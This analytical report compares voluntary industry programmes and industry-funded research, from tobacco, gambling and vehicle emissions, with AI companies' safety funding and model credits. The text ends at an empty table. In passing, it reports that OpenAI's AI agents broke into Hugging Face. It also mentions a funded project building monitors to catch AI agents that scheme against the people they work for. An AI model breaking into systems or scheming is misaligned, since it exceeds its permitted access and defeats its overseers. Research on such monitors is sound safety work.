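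The nuclear programme differed from Responsible Care in several ways, so it is hard to know which mattered most. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the commission could punish a member that did not cooperate. In a later summary for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes tend to have both an outside threat that disciplines members and impartial checks on whether they comply. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and an accident at one of them might bring customers to its rivals.

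The institute's record also gives some reason to doubt that voluntary programmes work best in public. It keeps its grades confidential because it expects plant staff to be more candid with inspectors if their answers are not published. Confidential grading would deserve little trust if the institute were the only inspector. But a regulator also makes its own visits and publishes its findings, so a company that ignores the institute's private criticism still risks public punishment.

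### Paying for gambling treatment in Britain

For most of this century, Britain relied on gambling companies to pay voluntarily for research on gambling addiction, its prevention and its treatment. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers power to impose a levy, but they did not use it for almost twenty years. Companies' licences required them to contribute, but the regulator did not say how much. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, asked each company for 0.1% of what it kept after paying out winnings. The government said in 2023 that some companies had given as little as £1.

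GambleAware received about £10 million in 2018–19. By then politicians and health officials were calling for a compulsory levy, and in 2019 five of the largest gambling companies promised to increase their contributions tenfold, to 1%, by 2023. Industry payments to GambleAware reached nearly £50 million in 2023–24.

Doubts about the source of GambleAware's money persisted after its funding grew. The charity decided how to spend the money, but the companies decided how much to give, so it depended on their goodwill. Critics also complained that the system favoured advice to individual gamblers over questions about the design of the games, a concern also raised about industry-funded research bodies in other fields. In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced that it would stop taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, saying that patients had objected to using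 services paid for by the industry. Matias and Epps similarly found that grieving families avoided scientists who took technology companies' money.

A compulsory levy replaced the voluntary system in April 2025. Online gambling companies pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%. Most other gambling businesses, such as bingo halls and arcades, pay 0.1% or 0.2%. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, roughly twice what GambleAware had been receiving. It set aside half for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research, and the companies no longer have any say in who receives the money. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026.

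There is no good measure of whether the voluntary payments reduced harm. In a new official survey in 2023, about 2.5% of adults in Great Britain had serious gambling problems, compared with well under 1% in earlier health surveys. The new survey used a different method, so the difference does not show that the problem grew. Even figures collected with a consistent method would reflect the effects of both treatment and online gambling, which became far more widespread over the same period.

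The voluntary system may have delayed the levy, because ministers who had the power to impose one could always answer that the industry was already paying. Voluntary payments were £10 million a year, while the levy was worth £100 million. If an earlier levy would have raised anything close to that, each year of delay lost more funding than the voluntary system raised in several years. The companies also grew during much of that time, while little public money was available to study how their newer products affected people.

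On the other reading, the voluntary payments built the services that the levy now funds. Industry money supported a national helpline, a network of treatment charities and the country's first specialist NHS gambling clinic, which opened in London in 2008. These organisations trained staff, learned how to reach people who hide their gambling, and produced evidence of unmet need that helped make the case for a levy. If the government had started from nothing in 2025, it would have had trouble spending £100 million well.

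After the NHS stopped taking the industry's money, it opened more clinics from its own budget, which weakens this second argument. It could presumably have done so earlier if ministers had wanted it to. But few ministers showed much interest in gambling addiction before the late 2010s, and people who called the helpline then got help they might not otherwise have received. The voluntary system may therefore have been better than nothing while nobody was proposing a levy, but worse than a levy once one was politically possible.

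The timing of the payments supports this view. The power to impose a levy existed from 2005, yet companies paid little until people in authority began to talk seriously about using it. In economists' models of voluntary action, firms take the threat of regulation into account. The British record suggests that an existing statutory power is a weak threat unless companies believe a minister might use it soon.

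### Who joins, and what the comparison leaves out

All of these records can mislead because firms choose whether to join. Suppose firms already planning to modernise would cut their pollution by 10% anyway, and other firms by 4%. If the first group joins a programme that adds 2 percentage points, members will cut pollution by 12% and outsiders by 4%. The programme will appear to add 8 points, four times its true effect.

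Selection bias can also make a voluntary programme look less effective than it was. Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. If they had old equipment that was expensive to replace, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would understate its effect. If they had put off cheap and easy improvements, they would have improved quickly anyway, and the comparison would overstate its effect. In Climate Challenge, the companies that joined at the launch had already invested more in pollution control and those that joined late had invested less, so the bias may have differed even between members of the same programme.

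Economists' corrections for this problem replace one assumption with another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that what a company learns at one plant does not reduce pollution at its others. Vidovic and Khanna avoid comparing different companies but cannot detect an improvement that a company makes at all its plants. This may be partly why competent researchers using the same emissions data still disagree about the 33/50 programme decades after it ended.

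It is hard to tell whether voluntary programmes weaken regulation by comparing industries that have them with industries that don't. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered unsafe. Such distrust also makes legislation more likely. An industry with a voluntary programme may therefore end up with more regulation than one without, even if the programme weakened that regulation. This could have happened in the American chemical industry, where strict new rules on air pollution followed soon after Responsible Care.

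Nuclear power and British gambling have no direct comparison group. Nobody can observe how American reactors would have performed after Three Mile Island with the same regulator but without the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or what would have happened if Britain had imposed its gambling levy in 2006. Comparisons with other countries offer some help, but those countries differ in their reactors, gambling laws and much else. Researchers who study AI companies' voluntary commitments face a similar difficulty, because most leading developers have made them and few comparable companies have not.

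## Studies of industry-sponsored research, from tobacco to AI

Sponsored research is easier to compare than voluntary programmes, because companies and governments often pay for studies of the same kind of product. If trials funded by drug companies reach favourable conclusions about drugs more often than other trials do, the funding is an obvious possible cause.

Industry funding can change the results researchers report, the questions they study (agenda distortion), and what the public thinks scientists have yet to settle. A company can therefore mislead the public even if every paper it funds is correct. Tobacco companies funded thousands of respectable papers while telling smokers that nobody yet knew whether cigarettes were dangerous.

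### Results that favour the sponsor

The fullest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

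Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared what studies reported about side effects, which was too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The sponsored studies were as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at *blinding*, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something that standard checks of trial quality do not detect.

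Sponsors may influence results through their choice of comparison. A company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's product, or against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats an existing treatment. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the reported outcome favoured that manufacturer's drug. Which of two drugs appeared better could therefore depend on which manufacturer sponsored the trial.

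Companies tend to pay for a large trial only once early results look promising, so their trials should succeed more often than those of a public agency that tests less promising treatments. This may explain part of the gap, so the figure of 1.27 can't be read as a measure of dishonesty.

The conclusions of sponsored studies are harder to excuse. They were 0.83 times as likely as those of independent studies to agree with the study's own results. If 90 out of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their data, about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Readers can avoid some of this bias by looking at the numbers and ignoring the summary, but few journalists or legislators have time to do that.

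For AI, these findings matter most when a company pays for a test of its own model. The company may choose the test, the version of the model and the rival to compare it with, much as a drug company chooses a dose. Drug trials face outside checks, including public registration and regulators who can demand the underlying data, and the bias could be larger in a field with fewer of them. The findings matter much less for a grant to repair hospital software, because that work does not evaluate the company's product.

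### Which questions researchers study

The gap in favourable findings between articles with and without industry involvement is much larger in nutrition research than in medicine. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* found that 13.4% of articles in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018 had food industry involvement. Of those, 55.6% had findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of a random sample of the other articles.

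However, the share of articles with unfavourable findings was similar in both groups. If companies had mainly been turning bad results into good ones, unfavourable findings should have been rarer in the articles they were involved in. The pattern fits better with companies choosing questions that could produce favourable findings, while independent researchers more often studied questions unrelated to the industry's interests.

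In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this kind of influence, covering industries that included tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol. Nineteen compared the topics that industry and other funders supported, and showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. As the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) explains, food companies typically sponsor research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets.

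Another seven studies used companies' internal documents. The documents show that companies in the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries deliberately built research programmes that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The companies promoted these programmes to outsiders through conferences and committees. The remaining ten studies asked researchers about their experience. Many said that industry money moved their work towards commercial applications, but their opinion of this tended to depend on whether they accepted such money.

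A separate review of research funded by food companies found that only two funders, Coca-Cola and a research centre run by the chocolate maker Mars, disclosed enough to analyse. More than 40% of the research was about physical activity. Exercise does affect health, but attributing obesity to a lack of exercise also suits a company that sells sugary drinks.

Differences in topic do not prove that anyone neglected a more important question. Suppose 50 scientists study how diet causes obesity and 50 study exercise. If a drinks company pays for 20 more scientists to study exercise, research on diet is unaffected. If it instead pays 20 of the diet scientists to switch to exercise, only 30 still study diet. The share of papers about exercise would rise in both cases, but research on diet would shrink only in the second. Most of the 19 comparisons can't distinguish between the two cases.

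Scholars also disagree about how common the problem is. Lisa Bero, who worked on both Lundh's review and Fabbri's, told a workshop that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found ties with industry skewed academic research and others that found no significant skew. It notes that many of these studies relied on interviews, and that researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

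Industry can also influence research it does not pay for. In the years before 1971, the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning a programme against tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the institute's leaders worked with the sugar industry on a plan to reduce the harm sugar does to teeth. During the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette. Officials thought the companies had knowledge the institute lacked and would eventually have to make any safer product. Both reasons were sensible, but involving companies in the planning also gave them a say in whether public money went towards making a product safer or getting people to use less of it.

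### How good science helped sell cigarettes

By the end of 1953, at least five published studies of smokers' health had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies turned to John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement in newspapers across the country, "A Frank Statement", promising to support disinterested research into smoking and health. The committee they founded to fund this research became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

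Harmon McAllister, the Council's last scientific director, described the scale of its research in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his testimony on behalf of the companies in a federal lawsuit. Between 1954 and 1999 the Council spent about $317 million and made 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. Its grantees published at least 6,400 papers, nearly all in peer-reviewed journals. In the mid-1990s these papers appeared most often in some of the world's most cited journals, including *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

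McAllister was a witness for the defence, but most of these figures come from annual reports that anyone can check. The Council also had some features that people now recommend for industry funding. A board of outside scientists rated the applications, and the Council's directors followed the board's advice closely. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished cancer researcher who had pioneered breeding genetically uniform laboratory mice.

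The historians Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor explain how this work still served the companies. Much of the money went to research on the basic biology of cancer and on possible causes other than smoking, such as heredity. A study of how cells divide can be excellent science and pose no threat to cigarette sales. *The Science for Profit Model* describes this as a general corporate strategy of funding research that may be sound in its methods but is certain to be "safe" for the industry because of its focus.

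The companies could benefit from funding scientists who believed that smoking was dangerous. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the Council was funding in 1989, the great majority said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. Their honest work allowed the industry to say that research was still under way. In 1963, for example, the industry's lobbying group told newspapers that the companies were on a crusade for research to answer questions about smoking and health. People who heard this could reasonably assume that the main question was still open.

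In a 1972 memo, a public relations specialist at the lobbying group wrote that for nearly twenty years the tobacco industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He listed encouraging objective scientific research as part of the same strategy. SourceWatch quotes the memo from the court's opinion in the lawsuit.

The Council's research contracts were less independent than its grants. It spent about $15 million on them, mostly for experiments in which mice inhaled cigarette smoke. The president of American Tobacco, Robert Heimann, complained in the 1970s that this shift to contracts "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". He may also have objected because these experiments were the most likely to implicate cigarettes. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke under one of the contracts, later testified that the Council had pressed him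 not to describe the resulting tumours as cancer.

The Council also ran "Special Projects", which McAllister left out of his totals. Industry lawyers helped choose these projects, which funded work that could be useful in court or before Congress. In 1965 a Yale professor wrote to the Council's lawyer asking for money to study data suggesting that cancers were no worse in smokers than in other patients. The reputation of the ordinary grants made projects like this look more respectable.

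In her 2006 ruling on the lawsuit, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for more than fifty years to deceive the public and, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents. The false statements she identified included a 1964 announcement that scientists independent of the industry would set the Council's research policy. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009), an appeals court upheld the verdict against the companies but not against the Council, which no longer operated.

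The ruling and McAllister's account of the grants are more compatible than they might seem. Scientists could be free to choose the best applications on cell biology while the companies created the Council, set its budget and decided how to describe its work to the public.

This case challenges the view that real output settles whether a contribution is worthwhile. The Council's papers were real research, and some may have helped to treat cancer, but the reassurance could have done more harm. Smoking killed roughly 400,000 Americans a year around 1990. If the reassurance delayed by one year a measure that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 4,000 more people would have died. To outweigh that, the Council's research would have had to save more than 4,000 people whom other research would not have saved. Many grantees were established scientists who might have found public money for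 the same work.

Nobody knows how long the actual delay was. The United States required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, but its Food and Drug Administration gained broad authority over tobacco only in 2009. The companies also advertised, lobbied and fought lawsuits, so the Council's grants caused at most part of the delay.

A legal settlement dissolved the Council in 1998, and Kessler's ruling banned American tobacco companies from setting up a similar body. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* nevertheless treats the industry's more recent presence at scientific events as a continuing effort to appear credible. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which operates outside the United States, announced that it would fund the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* presents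 this funding as a modern case of a tobacco company using science to create ignorance.

### The Health Effects Institute

Car makers have paid for research that supported stricter rules on pollution. In 1977 Congress made manufacturers responsible for showing that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks. The companies and the EPA each had reason to distrust research that the other controlled. In 1980 they set up the nonprofit Health Effects Institute and agreed to share its core costs equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

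Its rules are a good model of arm's-length funding:

- The government and the vehicle industry each pay about half of the core budget, so neither can claim that the other side bought the answer.
- An independent board governs the institute. The sponsors can suggest priorities, but they do not choose or direct the studies.
- One committee of scientists selects and oversees the research. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them.
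- The institute publishes all results, whichever side they help.
- It takes no position on what the rules should be.

The institute's best-known work concerned a study it had not commissioned. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults in six American cities, whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this Six Cities study when it proposed the first national limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

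Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality and refused to publish their records, but asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations and tested other explanations. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as the original 26%.

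This result was inconvenient for companies whose vehicles produce fine particles, and they had helped pay for the reanalysis. Their money, combined with the right rules, made the evidence for regulation more credible and the study much harder for opponents to dismiss. A reanalysis by the EPA alone would not have had the same effect, because critics already suspected the agency of wanting stricter limits.

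The case is a limited defence of company funding. Government agencies had paid for much of the original research, and the EPA issued its limits in 1997, three years before the reanalysis was finished. If the agency had waited, the institute's careful work would have delayed a rule that turned out to be justified. Car makers also shared the blame for fine particles with power stations and factories, so they had less at stake than tobacco companies did in research on smoking.

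One advantage the institute had over the Council for Tobacco Research was that a regulator, the EPA, paid half the cost and needed answers to questions that bore directly on its rules. Research that avoided the health effects of exhaust would have been useless to the EPA. Outside reviewers and freedom to publish can't explain the difference between the two organisations, because the Council's ordinary grants had both.

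Unlike the institute, the AI developers' joint AI Safety Fund has no regulator paying half of its costs. AI researchers also need a company's cooperation to see how millions of people use its product, whereas the institute's scientists could measure the air in a city without asking a car maker.

### What AI companies study

In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They looked at AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This showed that such ties were common, but not what the professors would have studied without them. Much of the work has since moved into the companies, where the main concern is what they let their own staff investigate and publish.

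In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used an AI model to sort the 1,178 by topic. If a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it according to each institution's share of the authors.

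Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Other researchers also cited the companies' work far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

The companies' safety research focused on models before release, mostly on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues found that companies paid much less attention than universities to bias, such as a model making more mistakes about one racial group than another. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people are using a product. Only 67 company papers (about 4% of the companies' work on generative AI) and 217 university papers (about 6% of the universities' work) matched.

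| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
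| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shares in the table suggest selective rather than general neglect. Companies were about twice as likely as universities to write about accuracy, which includes false statements by models and errors in the code they write. Customers notice these faults, so correcting them helps sell the product. Companies were less than half as likely as universities to write about medicine or misinformation, where much of the harm may fall on people other than the customer. One would expect this pattern if commercial interests influence the agenda, although the numbers of papers are small.

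Companies and universities both did almost no research on persuasion and addiction. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, despite lawsuits over teenagers who had harmed themselves. The gap is just as wide in universities, so company money can't fully explain it unless that money also influences what universities study. Lack of data is another possible reason, since outsiders cannot see users' conversations.

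The study's keyword search was crude. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician" but apparently not "patient" or "doctor", so it probably missed relevant papers. It also counted only published research, and companies may study how people use their products without publishing. The data end in March 2025, before OpenAI offered its grants for research on mental health and on teenagers. The grants address one of the gaps, though on terms OpenAI set.

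A company might also concentrate on alignment for non-commercial reasons. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which many safety researchers held before they joined a company. Someone with that belief would study alignment rather than advertising even at a university. Whether the agenda is distorted therefore depends partly on which dangers one thinks are most serious, which can't be determined by counting papers.

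Control over publication is more direct evidence of commercial influence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned how the work would look rather than whether it was correct. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish had less reason to start a project. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but readers of the published papers would not be able to see the selection they describe.

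Safety tests can also make a company look good even if it suppresses no results. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured anything distinct from general ability. They used tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of many models a single ability score, then compared that score with the model's results on the safety benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models also scored as safer. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

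Testers have since focused more on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A more capable model usually looks worse on these tests, so a company cannot pass them just by improving its product. But the tests still provide little information about what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to sort the papers on testing, and the models classified only about 15–35% as dealing substantially with AI in actual use. The proportion was similar for companies and universities.

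Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records of how people use AI. Approved academics would receive limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies that shared data and researchers who found problems. Outside researchers could then choose a question without first persuading a company to help, which would give them some of the independence that air pollution researchers have always had.

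Another difference is that tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous. Transformer points out that leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe, and then argue that they should build the technology quickly because they will do it more safely than others. Their research is therefore unlikely to persuade people that the danger is imaginary, but it could persuade them that a solution is on the way, which might weaken demand for a law just as much.

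### Money from outside the companies

One remedy is to fund safety research from other sources. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a fund that supports such research, argues that companies will prefer solutions that help them financially and may play down risks to protect sales. Researchers outside the companies can criticise them more freely and study subjects the companies neglect, such as the theory of alignment and how to make models resist deliberate attacks. Companies sometimes adopt the resulting methods later. The appeal adds that companies hire established researchers but do little to train new ones.

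The fund has an interest in this conclusion, but parts of it fit other evidence. The finding that companies write more about accuracy and less about misinformation suggests that different funders would support a different mix of research. Outside funding also supports some researchers whose careers do not depend on a company's goodwill, which matters if a company's own staff cannot publish bad news.

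However, independence from companies does not guarantee a wide range of views, because a few donors can distort a research agenda as easily as a few companies can. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations rely on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

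Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This research tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for it misguided, though others consider the work valuable. If he is right about the cause, a company has influenced the field through people who share its outlook, without having to fund the research itself.

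The distinction between company money and outside money may also blur. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings, which would let staff and early investors sell their shares. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

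The $40 billion is a projection for all causes and does not measure how much AI safety groups depend on AI wealth today. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, although Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient's money already pays for scrutiny of AI companies. It gave a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood did not need OpenAI's money to survive, so it had less to lose by criticising the company.

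A donor who owns AI shares has less control over researchers than a company does. The donor cannot withdraw access to a model or order a paper rewritten, and may be happy to fund the company's critics. But, like the OpenAI Foundation, the donor has less to give if the company loses value. If a foundation held $1 billion in AI shares and gave away 5% of their value each year, a strict law that halved the value of the shares would cut its annual giving from $50 million to $25 million. The groups it supports would have a financial reason to hope the law failed, even if nobody mentioned it to them.

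Share listings could reduce this problem as well as create it, because they make shares much easier to sell. If the foundation first sold 80% of its holding and bought unrelated investments, the same law would cut its giving only to $45 million. Donors could also commit money to research groups many years in advance, so that a fall in share prices would not affect grants already promised. Neither step would change the donors' opinions, and people who became rich by working at an AI company may keep its view of which dangers matter and which research is promising long after they sell their shares.

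## What AI developers have contributed and what it has achieved

In 2026 OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic announced about $1.5 billion of support for cyber defence, biosecurity and AI safety research. Roughly nine-tenths of it is in kind, mostly access to the companies' models. The table lists the main programmes and the older AI Safety Fund. It omits the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which has no timetable and also covers medical research.

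| Programme | Sum announced | Form | Who chooses recipients | Delivery and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants (2026) | More than $130 million | Cash | The foundation | Still finalising the grants in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September 2026) | $1 billion | Subsidised model access, training and support | OpenAI | Due for use by March 2027 |
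| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense (May 2026) | None stated | Free model use | OpenAI | Partners described plans at launch |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, Britain (October 2026) | £100 million from government, up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic | Public cash; company credits, access and support | A new independent nonprofit | No start date at launch |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Up to $104 million | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Anthropic | 629 patched flaws in open-source software by November |
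| Anthropic, state and local governments (June 2026) | Up to $15 million | Cyber-defence support | Anthropic | California and Texas had joined at launch |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund (August 2026) | $35 million | Credits | Anthropic | None reported at launch |
| AI Safety Fund (since 2023) | More than $10 million | Cash | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | Two rounds of research grants |

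### Cash from the OpenAI Foundation and the AI Safety Fund

The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 without setting a time frame (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, 2026). In March 2026 it set a target of granting $1 billion within a year. That is about 0.6% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, which Vox valued at $180 billion. At that pace, the full pledge would take 25 years to fulfill.

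Even so, the foundation is giving much more than it used to. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024, the nonprofit's grants totaled only $7.6 million. Most of the 2024 money went to AI safety research, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, an automated news summary.

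Much of the growth since then has been in other fields. In December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, and it has since added $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants support local communities and AI literacy. In April 2026 the foundation also announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

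Its main contribution to safety is the resilience programme of more than $130 million. Zaremba did not name the recipients when announcing that figure, so outsiders could not yet judge what the money would achieve. The plans include defences that OpenAI does not sell, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, so grants for those would not tie anyone to OpenAI's products.

The AI Safety Fund is far smaller but has named its recipients. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects that would share more than $5 million. One at Apollo Research builds monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against the people they work for, and another at the University of Illinois tests how well AI agents can hack. Applicants waited about a year after the fund asked for proposals in late 2024. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute,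 had closed, and the change of manager may have contributed to the delay.

More than 100 teams applied for those 11 grants, so money for this kind of research seems to have been scarce. This suggests that much of the funded work would not have happened without the grants, although some of the winners are established groups with other donors. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects, so the fund is probably winding down rather than about to grow.

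The British government has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million (about $480 million), while the American equivalent was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Safety Fund's total funding is about the same as the American agency's planned funding for that one year.

### Why a dollar of credits is not a dollar of cash

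Credits let the recipient use a company's models without paying. If the company counts them at list price, a $1 million gift costs it less than $1 million, because it pays only for the extra computing. The difference is large when the company has idle computers and shrinks when computing is scarce, since free use then displaces paid use.

Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, but credits only on the donor's product. A water company, for example, may already have more warnings about its software than its staff can handle. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* says of Daybreak that many utilities need more workers who understand the physical equipment they are defending, and that model access does not supply them.

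Recipients can also become dependent on the supplier. A utility that builds its security checks around one company's model must pay or rebuild them when the credits run out, so the donor may gain a customer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of its general access programme for security professionals, which made a special project part of the company's regular service.

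OpenAI's older grants for cyber defence also shifted towards the use of its own models. The programme began with $1 million for developing and measuring AI tools for defenders. In February 2026 OpenAI refocused it on the "large-scale deployment of our models" and committed $10 million in credits, according to a copy of its notice in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Researchers with promising ideas that did not use OpenAI's models then had less reason to apply.

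Credits can also be worth more than their list price. When Glasswing began, Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview, its most capable model, to the general public, so a software company that wanted to search its code with that model could not have used a cash grant to buy access.

Glasswing shows how much a donor's cost can differ from the announced sum. *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Suppose, for illustration, that the partners use all the credits, that computing costs Anthropic 40% of the list price, and that the partners would otherwise have bought $20 million of the same access.

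- Without the programme, Anthropic would have earned $20 million from those sales and spent $8 million on computing, for a profit of $12 million.
- With the programme, it earns nothing from the partners and spends $40 million on computing. It is therefore $52 million worse off, or $56 million after the donations.
- If the partners later buy services that bring Anthropic an expected profit of $15 million, the net cost falls to $41 million, about two-fifths of the announced $104 million.

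If computing were so scarce that Anthropic could have sold all of it to other customers at list price, the net cost would be $89 million.

The partners save the $20 million they would have spent. If they value the remaining $80 million of credits at half the list price, they gain another $40 million, and the donations bring the total benefit to $64 million. Anthropic gives up $41 million in this example, so credits can be an efficient way to help even when the announced sum overstates the sacrifice. But $20 million of the benefit pays for security work that the partners would have done anyway.

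Whether $41 million is a generous gift depends on the size of the company. It is about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and less than 0.1% for one that brings in $50 billion.

### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Glasswing has the most detailed public results of any of these programmes. Part of it helps companies search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

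Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic and its partners. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own products, the fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public records. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to being asked to take the results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

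Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Cornelißen compared Anthropic's figures for 2 November with a critical count by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
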